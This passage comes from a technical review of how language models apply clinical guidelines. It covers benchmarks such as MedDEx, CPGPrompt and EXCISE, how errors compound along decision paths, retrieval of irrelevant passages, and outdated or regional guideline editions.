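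Models also seem to do worst on these early choices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 1,586 decision points from US cancer guidelines, apparently from memory. The best score was 49.7% for choosing among options within a pathway, 19.1% for choosing the pathway itself, and 14.0% for moving a patient to another section of the same guideline. The scoring was strict, so the differences between these scores are more informative than the scores themselves. In 3% to 9% of cases, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not choose it, which resembles the gap in CPGBench between recognizing a recommendation and following it.

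### How errors compound

Suppose a path through a guideline has five steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model gets all five right in 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of cases, so it makes at least one error for almost one patient in four. With ten steps, it gets every step right in only 59.9% of cases.

Errors may not be independent, because some records are harder to read than others and errors can concentrate in the same patients. The model would get the whole path right for 95% of patients if all the errors fell on the same 5%, and for 75% if no patient had more than one error. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst possible one.

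The lung cancer data can be used to check the independence assumption against real errors. The table compares the share of patients with all three codes right to the share expected if errors in the codes were independent, which is the product of the three separate accuracies.

| Who assigns the stage | T right | N right | M right | All three, if independent | All three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
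| The model | 27.1% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Fixed rules, from facts the model extracts | 52.5% | 70.8% | 67.4% | 25.1% | 26.9% |

The prediction is nearly right for the fixed rules. The model's own errors cluster more, so it gets all three codes right almost twice as often as it would if its errors were independent, but still only 8.1% of the time.

The multiplication also assumes that every error makes the final recommendation wrong. As the overlooked lymph node shows, a model can take a wrong step and still arrive at the right treatment. Shen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B chose the right action in 58.7% of their 300 test cases, but justified it with the right facts and rule in only 50% to 52%. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) also gives a case in which two valid sequences of decisions lead to the same answer, so a different path is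 not always a mistake. Accuracy on the final recommendation can therefore be higher than accuracy on the path, and multiplying the step accuracies does not predict either exactly.

### MedDEx: a model reads, rules decide

Lu and colleagues built MedDEx so that ordinary software handles the branching instead of the model. The model first reads the record and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as cell type, mutations, surgery and earlier treatment, and notes the evidence on tumor size, lymph nodes and spread. The software then calculates the stage and picks one of the nine scenarios, and the model writes a treatment plan using only the guideline text for that scenario.

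The main test used 1,000 real lung cancer records, each in Chinese and English, with the treating clinician's plan as the reference. The researchers ran three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives the English results for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model assigned the two plan scores, which run from 0 to 100, by comparing each plan with the clinician's.

| Method | Exact stage | Plan, given the correct stage | Plan, from the record alone |
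|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 2.2% | 52.9 | 45.5 |
| Retrieved guideline passages | 2.6% | 49.9 | 46.3 |
| MedAgents (several model "specialists" confer) | 6.3% | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| LCAgent (rules that rely on a free-text patient summary) | 10.2% | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| MedDEx | 26.9% | 65.5 | 57.6 |

MedDEx had the best staging accuracy in all six combinations of model and language, and the best plans in five of the six when it was given the correct stage. But with Qwen3-8B in Chinese, working from the record alone, its plans scored 53.9, only slightly above the 53.4 for a direct prompt and below the 57.4 for LCAgent.

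When the models had the correct stage, retrieved passages lowered the plan score relative to a direct prompt in four of the six combinations. The direct prompt may not be a true unaided baseline, though, because the paper says in one place that it contained only the task and in another that every method had the same guideline knowledge.

Agreement with a clinician's plan also doesn't quite measure adherence to guidelines, because real treatment decisions reflect patients' preferences, the availability of drugs and doctors' experience as well as guidelines, as Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) point out in *CancerGUIDE*. For their own benchmark, 13 oncologists traced 121 lung cancer patients through the guideline by hand, which took more than 130 hours.

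Lu and colleagues also ran MedDEx on the cases from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the reference answer comes from the guideline. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx scored 96.3 for its conclusions, while the best method that left the decisions to the model scored 83.7. Lu and colleagues compiled the rules from the same decision trees that had produced the answer key, so once the facts were right, the rules were almost certain to produce the answer in the key. On a third benchmark, which used multiple-choice questions, MedDEx's lead was only 0.3 points (69.7 against 69.4).

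### What each part of MedDEx contributes

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers changed one part at a time, again with Qwen2.5-7B in English.

| Change | Plan, given the correct stage | Plan, from the record alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model, not the rules, chooses the scenario | −4.7 | −3.2 |
| The model, not the rules, calculates the stage | 0 | −1.3 |
| The model receives all nine guidelines, not the selected one | −15.7 | −12.7 |

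The first change affects only who chooses the scenario. The model still writes its plan from one scenario's text, but more often from the wrong one. The last change isolates the benefit of narrowing the text, since the model is given all nine guidelines, including the right one. Its plans were better with a single guideline that was sometimes the wrong one (60.8) than with all nine (49.8).

With all nine guidelines, MedDEx scored slightly below the direct prompt's 52.9. Most of its advantage in treatment planning therefore depends on giving the model only a small part of the guidance. On this evidence, using rules to select that part scores about five points higher than letting the model select it.

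Removing the stage calculator cut exact staging accuracy by 18.8 points, from 26.9% to 8.1%, but lowered the score for final plans by only 1.3 points. This is mostly because the tree branches on whether there is distant spread, whether the tumor is T3 or T4, and whether the nodes are N2 or N3. Confusing T1a with T1b makes the stage wrong but doesn't change the scenario. In a separate test of scenario choice, removing the calculator reduced the share of patients placed in the right scenario only from 67.0% to 65.3%. A hospital that judged the system by its staging accuracy would underrate its treatment plans, although a wrong stage in the notes can still mislead later readers.

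Replacing free-text summaries with fixed fields raised the final plan score by an average of 9.0 points, and calculating the stage by rule added 2.1. With a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model, the same rules put only 24.7% of patients in the right scenario. LCAgent's poor results in English probably have a similar cause.

### Why more reasoning did not always help

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model the completed form and the correct stage, and asked it only to choose the scenario. They then added aids one by one.

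| Who chooses the scenario | Right scenario | Right broad group | Right scenario, no distant spread | Right scenario, distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| + the written entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
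| Fixed rules | 79.9% | 94.2% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The first two rows directly measure how much supplied text helps on two branches of one guideline, which is rarely done. The written rules added 44 points for patients with distant spread and none for the others. The scenario names alone may be enough to place a patient who has just had surgery. A patient with distant spread needs several checks in the right order, and the model rarely got them right without the text. Even with the text, it scored 38 points lower than software that applied the same rules.

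Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of patients placed in the right broad group from 75.2% to 94.2%, as high as the fixed rules, but did not improve the choice within the group. Adding worked examples made that choice much worse, and taking a majority vote over five attempts barely changed the result (36.1%). The paper does not establish why the examples made the choice worse, but a small model may copy them instead of applying the rules to the new patient.

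The fixed rules reach only 79.9% because the reference scenarios come from a keyword search of the clinicians' plans. In some of the remaining 20%, the doctor may not have followed the guideline, or the search may have misclassified the plan.

The plans also improved much less than the choice of scenario did. In the earlier comparison, the model apparently chose from the bare list. If so, it would have picked the right scenario 38.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the rules, yet the plans differed by only 4.7 points. Neighboring scenarios may share many treatments, or the scoring may be too lenient to separate them.

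Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger Qwen models, each of which comes in a version trained to reason at length and a version that answers directly. The reasoning versions' final decisions were about as accurate or slightly more accurate, but their steps matched the guideline's path less well. Extra reasoning can also take a lot of computation and time. On the multiple-choice benchmark, MedAgents made 20.7 model calls and took 152 seconds per case, while MedDEx made two calls, took about one second and was equally accurate.

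### CPGPrompt: whether to refer, and where

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer the question at every branch. A language model first converts the guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions, which people check. Software then goes through the tree, asking GPT-4o one question at a time, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a sudden, extremely severe headache). A yes usually triggers an action and ends the questioning, while a no leads to the next question.

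The researchers converted guidelines for headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer into decision trees, then had a language model write short patient descriptions from the trees. They scored the system on whether it made a referral and on whether it chose the exact pathway. They used F1, which combines the share of the system's choices that were correct with the share of correct choices it found, and has a maximum of 1.

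| | Headache | Low back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient descriptions | 128 | 99 | 96 |
| Of these, labeled as referrals | 98 | 99 | 91 |
| Possible actions | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| **F1, referral or not** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **F1, exact pathway** | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| One clear finding | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| One finding present, another ruled out | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Several findings present | 0.41 | 0.73 | – |
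| No finding that calls for action | 0.06 | – | 1.00 |

The system never missed a referral, but neither would a system that referred everybody. Every back pain patient counted as a referral, so referring everybody would also have scored 1.00. On headache, it would have scored 0.87, compared with the system's 0.90. The published figures imply that the system referred about 21 of the 30 headache patients who did not need a referral.

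Choosing the exact pathway was harder in all three conditions, and patients with one clear finding were easier to place than patients with several, or with one present and another ruled out. Headache had by far the most possible actions, which may account for part of its low score. It also depends on symptoms that notes often list as absent, and Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to refer such patients as a precaution. Prostate cancer pathways mostly depend on laboratory values, which need less interpretation, although the perfect score for patients needing no action is based on only five descriptions. In back pain, the model had trouble with timing, such as distinguishing a first episode within 12 weeks from pain that had not improved after several weeks.

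False alarms add up because the tree asks the most urgent questions first and one wrong yes ends the questioning. As a result, the system usually stopped earlier than the guideline's path did. If GPT-4o wrongly answered yes to 5% of questions, and its errors were independent, a patient who should pass 24 questions would get through all of them only 29% of the time. Stopping early protects patients who have an emergency but leads to unnecessary referrals for many others.

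These scores may overstate the system's ability, because some descriptions named the finding needed to choose a branch of the tree. The study also did not test GPT-4o with the guideline as ordinary text, so it cannot show whether the tree helped.

### Rules or free reading

The best argument for converting a guideline into rules is the experiment on scenario choice, where software was right 20 points more often than a model given the same facts and written rules. Software also gives the same answer every time and records each branch, so a doctor can see whether a bad plan began with a misread fact or a wrong rule. In the Berlin heart valve study, a simple program matched the best language models. But Lu and colleagues tested only small models, and a current large model might follow written rules much more reliably.

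Writing the rules now takes less work because language models can draft them. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code for MedDEx, and the researchers reviewed it, though without independent clinical validation. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn the diagnostic parts of two NICE cancer guidelines into about 100 rules. Clinicians judged most of them correct. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also failed to encode that the pancreas should be scanned before the bile duct is drained. On 20 patient descriptions, the rules produced 77% of the recommendations that clinicians expected, and 89% of the rules' recommendations were right.

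Some guidance does not fit the format. Shen and colleagues began with 4,750 candidate recommendations and ended with 2,793 working functions after discarding duplicates, vague statements and trees that failed their checks. These functions are easier to test than the original guideline, but they cover less.

Each revision of a guideline means repeating some of the work of turning it into rules. NICE, for example, published its lung cancer guideline in 2019 and updated it in 2024. A retrieval system needs only the new document, while a rule system needs somebody to find the changed recommendations, rewrite the affected branches and test them again. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied repeated cross-checks between two models as an aid to such updates in *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*. Even if models do most of the rewriting, a clinician has to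 approve it, because a wrong threshold in the code would affect every patient who reaches that branch.

Missing facts are a serious problem for rule-based systems. In Gupta and colleagues' system, anything the record does not mention counts as false, so a patient whose notes omit jaundice is treated as having none. MedDEx has a similar weakness. Its current entry rules place a patient with distant spread whose tumor has not been tested for mutations in the scenario for tumors without a mutation. Models that read freely, without such rules, are not reliably better at noticing these gaps. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the best model asked for the right missing information in only 24.1% of the cases that required it. Compulsory fields in the patient record would help both approaches. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*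 suggests introducing them alongside machine-readable guidelines.

A decision tree can also send patients down a branch that wasn't meant for them. MedDEx classifies a tumor as operable if the patient has no distant spread and meets none of the earlier conditions, and no entry rule checks whether the patient is fit enough for surgery. The model that writes the plan may detect the problem, but by then it has only the guideline text for operable tumors. When Shen and colleagues adapted CPGPrompt to four general medical benchmarks, which its trees were not designed for, average accuracy fell by 13.1 points, while ordinary retrieval raised it by 0.8.

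One alternative for complex patients is to keep several treatment options open. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes a system that lists the reasonable treatments, the conditions for each and the findings that would change the plan. Doctors who used it covered more of the requirements that specialists had set for each case than doctors who only had retrieval from the same knowledge base. The differences were largest in naming the possible pathways and the conditions for entering or leaving them.

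## Whether models ignore irrelevant text

When a search returns five guidelines for a patient who needs one, the prompt contains four that do not apply. One view is that a capable model ignores those four, so an imprecise search does little harm. The opposing view is that the extra text makes answers worse, so a bad search can be worse than none. The second view has some support, since a small model wrote much worse lung cancer plans from nine guidelines than from one. But all nine covered the same disease, which makes them harder to ignore than an unrelated guideline.

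A direct test would ask a model for a plan for a patient with suspected appendicitis, first without any guideline and then with an asthma guideline in the prompt. If the model ignores irrelevant text, the plan should stay the same, and m in the accounting identity should equal the unaided baseline for the same cases. If the text misleads the model, m should be lower.

Models also change their answers from run to run, so the test needs a second unaided run for comparison. If the plan changes in 8% of cases between two unaided runs, a change in 9% of cases with the asthma guideline would mean very little, while a change in 20% would be a real effect. This effect might not show up in average adherence, because ten plans that improved would cancel out ten that got worse.

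Length is another complication, since long prompts can lower accuracy whatever they contain. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which tests how models respond to false medical evidence, controls for this by replacing the evidence with random sentences from clinical trials, matched to it in length.

### The missing control

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models ignore irrelevant text when given clinical guidelines. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested 20 models, from Gemma 2 2B to Claude Opus 4.1, on 33 questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Each model answered every question under three conditions, for a total of 99 tests per model: with passages that contained the answer, with those passages mixed with misleading ones, and with only plausible passages that did not contain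 the answer.

The design could show how much the wrong passages changed the answers, but the main results give only one accuracy figure per model for each type of question. On the multiple-choice questions, 13 of the 18 models listed got everything right. These figures probably cover only one of the three conditions, because every published accuracy is a multiple of one eighteenth, and the study's 18 multiple-choice questions would produce 54 answers across three conditions. If the figures did cover all three, the misleading passages did those 13 models no harm. The study also didn't test the models without any passages, and even the wrong passages came from guidance on the right therapy.

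Chen and colleagues also nearly included the control. Their prompt allows a model to reply that the guideline is not applicable, but every case comes with its matching guideline, so that reply is never correct. Swapping guidelines between cases would add the control with little extra work.

There is better evidence that short, relevant text does no harm. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian rules for prescribing, billing, vaccination and similar matters. Each model answered every question with and without the clause that settles it. Only 26 pairs of answers, less than 1% of the total, went from right to wrong when the clause was added, which is no more than ordinary variation between runs would produce. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so this result applies to recent systems. Running the same questions with an unrelated clause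 would test whether those systems ignore irrelevant text.

### Noticing, citing and being influenced

Without the direct test, the evidence comes from studies that measure different things that could all be called ignoring a text. A model may identify a text as irrelevant, which researchers can check by asking it or by examining its internal states. It may not cite the text. Or it may give the same answer it would have given without the text. Irrelevant guidelines can harm patients only if they change the answer, and measuring that requires running the case with and without the text.

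A model's references are a poor guide to how much the retrieved documents influenced its answer. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions from noisy search results. Their answers were highly relevant but drew mostly on what the models had learned in training, and their claims often did not come from the documents they cited. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 out of 1 on a measure of whether the cited documents supported its claims.

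Agreement with a text does not prove influence either, because an answer can agree with a passage that the model never used. A model can also reject a passage's main claim while borrowing a detail from it. These possibilities complicate the classification used by Sivakumar and colleagues, who sort answers by whether the search found the necessary information and whether a language model judges that the answer adheres to the retrieved text. They call an answer a "correct rejection" when the search fails and adherence is low.

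### An expert audit of retrieved passages

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* traced evidence from retrieval to citation to the final answer. Half of its 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation platform and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages, producing 800 answers. Each question had a list of must-have statements, the facts that an adequate answer has to include, for a total of 1,924 statements.

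Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine were medical students, who checked which must-have statements each passage supported and which passages each answer cited. The other nine were residents and fellows, who checked whether the answers were true and complete without knowing which model wrote them or whether it used retrieval.

The search performed badly. Only 21.8% of the passages it returned supported a must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions none did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. The collection was mostly PubMed and Wikipedia, with guidelines making up little more than 1%. A hospital that searched only guidelines would avoid errors like this one, though not necessarily subtler ones.

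The fourth row of this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Must-have statements in the retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Must-have statements in the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Irrelevant passages that the model cited | 19% | 10% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
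| Answers without a factual error, unaided | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers without a factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones because the prompt contained more than three times as many irrelevant passages. They could still partly tell the two apart, since each model was more than twice as likely to cite a given relevant passage as a given irrelevant one.

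"Irrelevant" has a narrow meaning here, since a passage can be on the right topic and still contain none of the required facts. For example, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and did not examine safety. In a collection of guidelines, passages like this are more likely than one about a comic-book character.

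Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers without a factual error fell by 6 points for GPT-4o (12 of 200 answers) and by 1 point for Llama, though the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual. The share of complete answers fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 points for Llama.

The clearest sign of influence is in the must-have statements that none of the 16 passages supported. Llama's answers covered 46.7% of these statements without retrieval and 39.4% with it, so the passages apparently led Llama to leave out facts it would otherwise have included. GPT-4o's coverage fell only from 58.1% to 56.4%.

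The paper also compares facts by whether the model cited a passage that supported them. For GPT-4o, coverage rose from 63.7% to 66.8% when it cited such a passage, and fell from 63.2% to 58.8% when it had one but did not cite it. This is weaker evidence that citing the right passage improves an answer, because a model that omits a fact has no reason to cite a source for it. Grouping facts by citation therefore partly groups them by whether the answer included them.

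### Removing irrelevant passages before the model reads them

The researchers then changed the search to address these failures. Their improved pipeline works as follows.

1. The model answers the question without retrieval and explains its reasoning.
2. The software searches with that answer instead of the original question, because the answer may name diseases and drugs that the question does not.
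3. A filter checks each of the top 256 passages and keeps those that appear to contain supporting evidence. The filter is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained on the experts' relevance judgements.
4. The model answers again with the highest-ranked passages that remain. If the filter rejects every passage, the model answers without any.

The table shows how many points each kind of retrieval added to the unaided score on five sets of medical questions (2,374 in total) and on 1,278 cases published in JAMA.

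| Model | Questions, ordinary retrieval | Questions, improved retrieval | JAMA cases, ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved pipeline beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested on the question sets. It did not raise GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5 27B, the two strongest, above their unaided scores. On 2,019 real dermatology records, Llama 3.1 8B ranked a documented diagnosis first 10.5 points more often with the improved pipeline than unaided, and 8.2 points more often with ordinary retrieval. But dermatologists who reviewed 40 of these cases found that the model had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whichever method it used.

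Ordinary retrieval hurt GPT-5.4 the most, even though it was the strongest of the four models in the table. A model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. GPT-5.4's loss on the JAMA cases is the best evidence here that a fairly recent model does not simply ignore unhelpful passages.

It is less clear why the improved pipeline recovered most of that loss. The filter may have removed misleading text. But the search also started from the model's own answer, so it probably returned passages that agreed with that answer, which would tend to leave the score unchanged. In one child's case, a model first suspected parvovirus, so the search looked for evidence about parvovirus and missed the passages on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. Tests on the Llama models showed that the new search and the filter each helped, but GPT-5.4 may have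 responded differently.

The filter's F1 score for spotting relevant passages was only 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the same model without the special training and 0.44 for GPT-4o. In a set of JAMA cases that the experts checked, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited after filtering were still irrelevant.

### Twenty unrelated documents

A test with clearly unrelated text produced much larger losses. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 100 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. They chose questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. The models answered without retrieval, with the retrieved abstracts, and with those abstracts plus 20 unrelated documents. Earlier research had found that irrelevant passages can lower accuracy, but this test also compared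 small and large models on the same questions.

The scores below are averages over four search methods.

| Model | Unaided | Relevant abstracts | Plus 20 unrelated documents | Change from unaided, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 48% | 33% | −13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 28% | −13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 52% | 27% | −14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 62% | 29% | −12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 36% | 25% | −13 |

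With unrelated documents, every model scored lower than it did unaided, whichever search method was used, and the larger models lost as much as the smaller ones. This included Llama 3.1 70B, which had gained 21 points from the relevant abstracts.

However, these scores are suspiciously low. A model that ignored all the documents would have scored about the same as it did unaided, yet four of the five models scored below the roughly one-third expected from random guessing. They may have started answering "maybe" far too often, or stopped giving answers in the expected format. Either would be a failure, but a different one from following advice in an unrelated document. The extra documents also made the prompts much longer, and no condition separated the effect of length from that of irrelevance.

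The same paper's main experiments suggest that a small amount of poor text does much less harm. Each model received five passages at a time, which in some runs came from Yahoo Answers, a general question-and-answer site. On multiple-choice medical questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.4% unaided and 86.5% with the Yahoo passages, while Qwen2.5 72B fell from 85.6% to 84.0%. The three smaller models lost between 1.9 and 4.5 points. Larger models seemed to cope better than smaller ones with five passages, but not with about 25 documents.

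### How far the results apply to newer models

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no frontier systems, and their models date from 2024, so a current model may not lose 13 points when a search returns some unrelated guidelines. Extra text has not hurt several newer models. In *When Cases Get Rare*, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse with five retrieved case reports than with one. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash's adherence levelled off rather than fell as it retrieved more irrelevant monographs.

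GPT-5.4 did worse with ordinary retrieval, which is the main evidence that newer models don't always ignore irrelevant text. The retrieved passages came from a search for text similar to the question, so many were probably on a related topic. The Gemini models' wrong-subgroup errors also came from closely related text. Newer models therefore probably ignore an asthma guideline in a case of appendicitis, but they may still follow a guideline for a disease that resembles the patient's. None of these experiments tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, with irrelevant text.

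### EXCISE: when a model follows a sentence that doesn't fit

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) show that a model can identify a detail as irrelevant and still be misled by it. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of four-option medical exam questions. In one case, the correct answer was "smudge cells". The added sentence mentioned that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to "teardrop cells". When the model reasoned step by step, its output described the parrot as a red herring but then used it as a clue anyway.

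The test is deliberately severe. A language model wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that pushed that model hardest towards a mistake. Nine open models with up to 27 billion parameters lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy. They lost 7 to 13 points on average on an earlier benchmark whose distractors had not been selected this way. When Hong and colleagues told three models to ignore irrelevant information, accuracy fell by another 0.2 to 0.5 points.

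EXCISE is designed to find the misleading sentence and remove its effect. It relies on attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier words to process later ones.

1. The model answers the question, and the software records the margin m between its scores for the top two options.
2. The software reruns the question once for each sentence in the case, each time blocking attention to that sentence. The sentence's influence is m minus the new margin between the same two options. The most influential sentence becomes the suspect.
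3. The model reads each sentence alone, then the rest of the case alone. The software compares the internal states from the two readings by cosine similarity, after removing a component that all the texts share.
4. The software calculates how many standard deviations the suspect's similarity falls below the average for the other sentences. If the result exceeds a set threshold, EXCISE uses the answer from the run in which it blocked the suspect. Otherwise the original answer stands.

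Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores "teardrop cells" 2.0 higher than "smudge cells". With the parrot sentence blocked, "smudge cells" scores 1.5 higher, so the margin becomes −1.5 and the sentence's influence is 3.5. Blocking a blood test result might reduce the margin only to 1.2, an influence of 0.8. The parrot sentence has the larger influence and fits badly with the rest of the case, so EXCISE blocks it.

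Step 4 is necessary because the most influential sentence in an ordinary case is often an important symptom or test result. When the researchers skipped this check, accuracy on questions without a distractor fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points. The results below include the check.

| Model | With distractor | With distractor and EXCISE | Gain in points | No distractor | No distractor, with EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
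| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 57.4% | 16.7 | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3 Meerkat 8B | 37.7% | 59.2% | 21.4 | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 56.4% | 22.8 | 63.4% | 61.7% |

EXCISE recovered most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions without a distractor. The distractor was the sentence that fitted the case worst in 78% to 93% of the questions where it had turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with about 15% by chance. The model's internal states therefore contained the information needed to spot the distractor, even when the model's answer followed it.

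It is debatable whether this means the model notices that the sentence is irrelevant. The software gets the signal by having the model read the sentence and the rest of the case separately, then makes a comparison that the model may never make while answering. But the experiment does show that detecting irrelevant text and ignoring it are separate problems.

The method is not ready to filter guidelines. It needs access to a model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI do not give their customers, and it works only on multiple-choice questions. Its distractors were single sentences in the patient's description rather than whole guidelines. A guideline for a similar disease might fit the case well enough to pass the check. Hong and colleagues also exclude false or misleading guideline statements from the method's scope. Catching those requires checking whether the text is correct,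 not just relevant, and outdated and foreign guidelines raise the same problem.

### When a model discards too much

A model that disregards supplied text too readily may miss a recommendation it needs. Hong and colleagues found an extreme example when they switched off the attention heads, small components of the model, that earlier research had linked to distraction. Across four models, this raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong answer. When the sentence pointed to the correct answer, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9%, because the models had started to avoid whatever the sentence suggested. When the researchers instead blocked attention to the sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both situations. This was close to the models' accuracy without the sentence, as would be expected if they ignored it.

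The first method would have looked successful in a test that used only misleading text. The same could happen with guidelines. The woman with hepatitis C who also takes amiodarone needs a passage on drug interactions, but a filter favoring text about her liver disease might discard it as a passage about heart drugs. The fact that she takes amiodarone could also seem irrelevant among details of her hepatitis.

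Relying on memory has a similar drawback. The models in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* that answered mostly from memory scored well on the test questions, but answering this way would fail with a hospital protocol missing from their training data. Current models seem to use a short rule when it clearly applies. In Epstein's test, supplying the relevant clause corrected 684 of 765 wrong answers (89%). The models did not have to find that clause among other text, so a real search would probably correct fewer.

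Gemini 3.8 Flash fell 1.9 points short of the identity's prediction, which gives a rough idea of how often a filter could discard the right monograph and still help. The right monograph adds 9.3 points, and the search finds it in about 83% of cases. Even if irrelevant monographs caused the whole shortfall and a filter removed all of them, the filter would lose more points than it gained if it discarded the right monograph in more than about a quarter of the cases where the search had found it. If irrelevant monographs caused only half of the shortfall, the limit would be about one case in eight.

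## Outdated guidelines and guidelines from another country

A capable model can probably tell that an asthma guideline in its prompt is irrelevant to a patient with appendicitis. An outdated appendicitis guideline, or one from another health system, is harder to reject because it covers the right disease and the right kind of patient, and may be correct on nearly every point. To reject it, a model has to compare the guideline's date and intended country with today's date and the patient's location, and the prompt may contain none of these.

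Two editions of a guideline share most of their wording, so an embedding model gives them nearly identical vectors, and cosine similarity cannot show which edition is current. If a hospital's collection contains both, the search may well return both.

### Patients who fall between two editions

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested both problems on the seven Gemini models. For outdated advice, they compared the US monographs of December 2025 with those of September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 topics between those dates, 140 of them with substantive clinical changes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 630 cases from the changes. For regional differences, Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the US and international editions of 82 monographs and wrote 731 pairs of cases. Each pair describes the same patient, once in the United States and once in a country such as the United Kingdom.

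In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The older edition recommends drugs only at a risk of 10% or higher, so he would get advice on diet and exercise. The newer edition lowers the threshold to 7.5%, so he should also start medication. In a case comparing regional editions, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a ten-year risk of 4.5%. The US edition recommends a statin for everyone with diabetes between 40 and 75, whatever their risk. The international edition follows NICE, which routinely offers a statin at a risk of 10% or higher, so she would not get one.

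The grader then judged whether each plan followed the edition that applied to the patient. The researchers had checked this grader against physicians on ordinary cases, but not on these.

### Gains from the right edition

The table compares these tests with the core benchmark of 3,200 cases. All figures are averages over the seven models, and some are calculated from the published scores. "Right monograph" means the models were directly given the full text of the current or regionally matching edition.

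| Cases | Unaided | Right monograph | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain from web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core benchmark (US) | 77.4% | 86.9% | 9.5 | 42% | 0.8 |
| Recently changed advice (US) | 70.9% | 85.9% | 15.0 | 52% | 4.6 |
| Regional pairs, US patient | 69.2% | 82.4% | 13.2 | 43% | −0.4 |
| Regional pairs, international patient | 58.1% | 77.0% | 18.9 | 45% | 4.2 |

The monograph raised scores by the most points where the models were least likely to know the rule. The share of errors it removed varied much less, so most of the extra gain came from lower baselines rather than from the text being more effective.

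The comparison with the core benchmark also exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar rules. The researchers built the targeted cases to expose disagreements between editions. They placed patients close to thresholds and had the grader look for one specific recommendation. This design seems to lower scores by itself. On the regional pairs, the models scored about eight points lower for US patients than on the core benchmark, although both sets of cases use US guidance.

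Comparing the two halves of the regional pairs is fairer, because the patient and the grading method are the same. The right monograph added 5.7 points more for international patients than for US ones. This is decent evidence that the gain is larger when a model does not know the rule, though international recommendations may also differ in how hard they are to apply.

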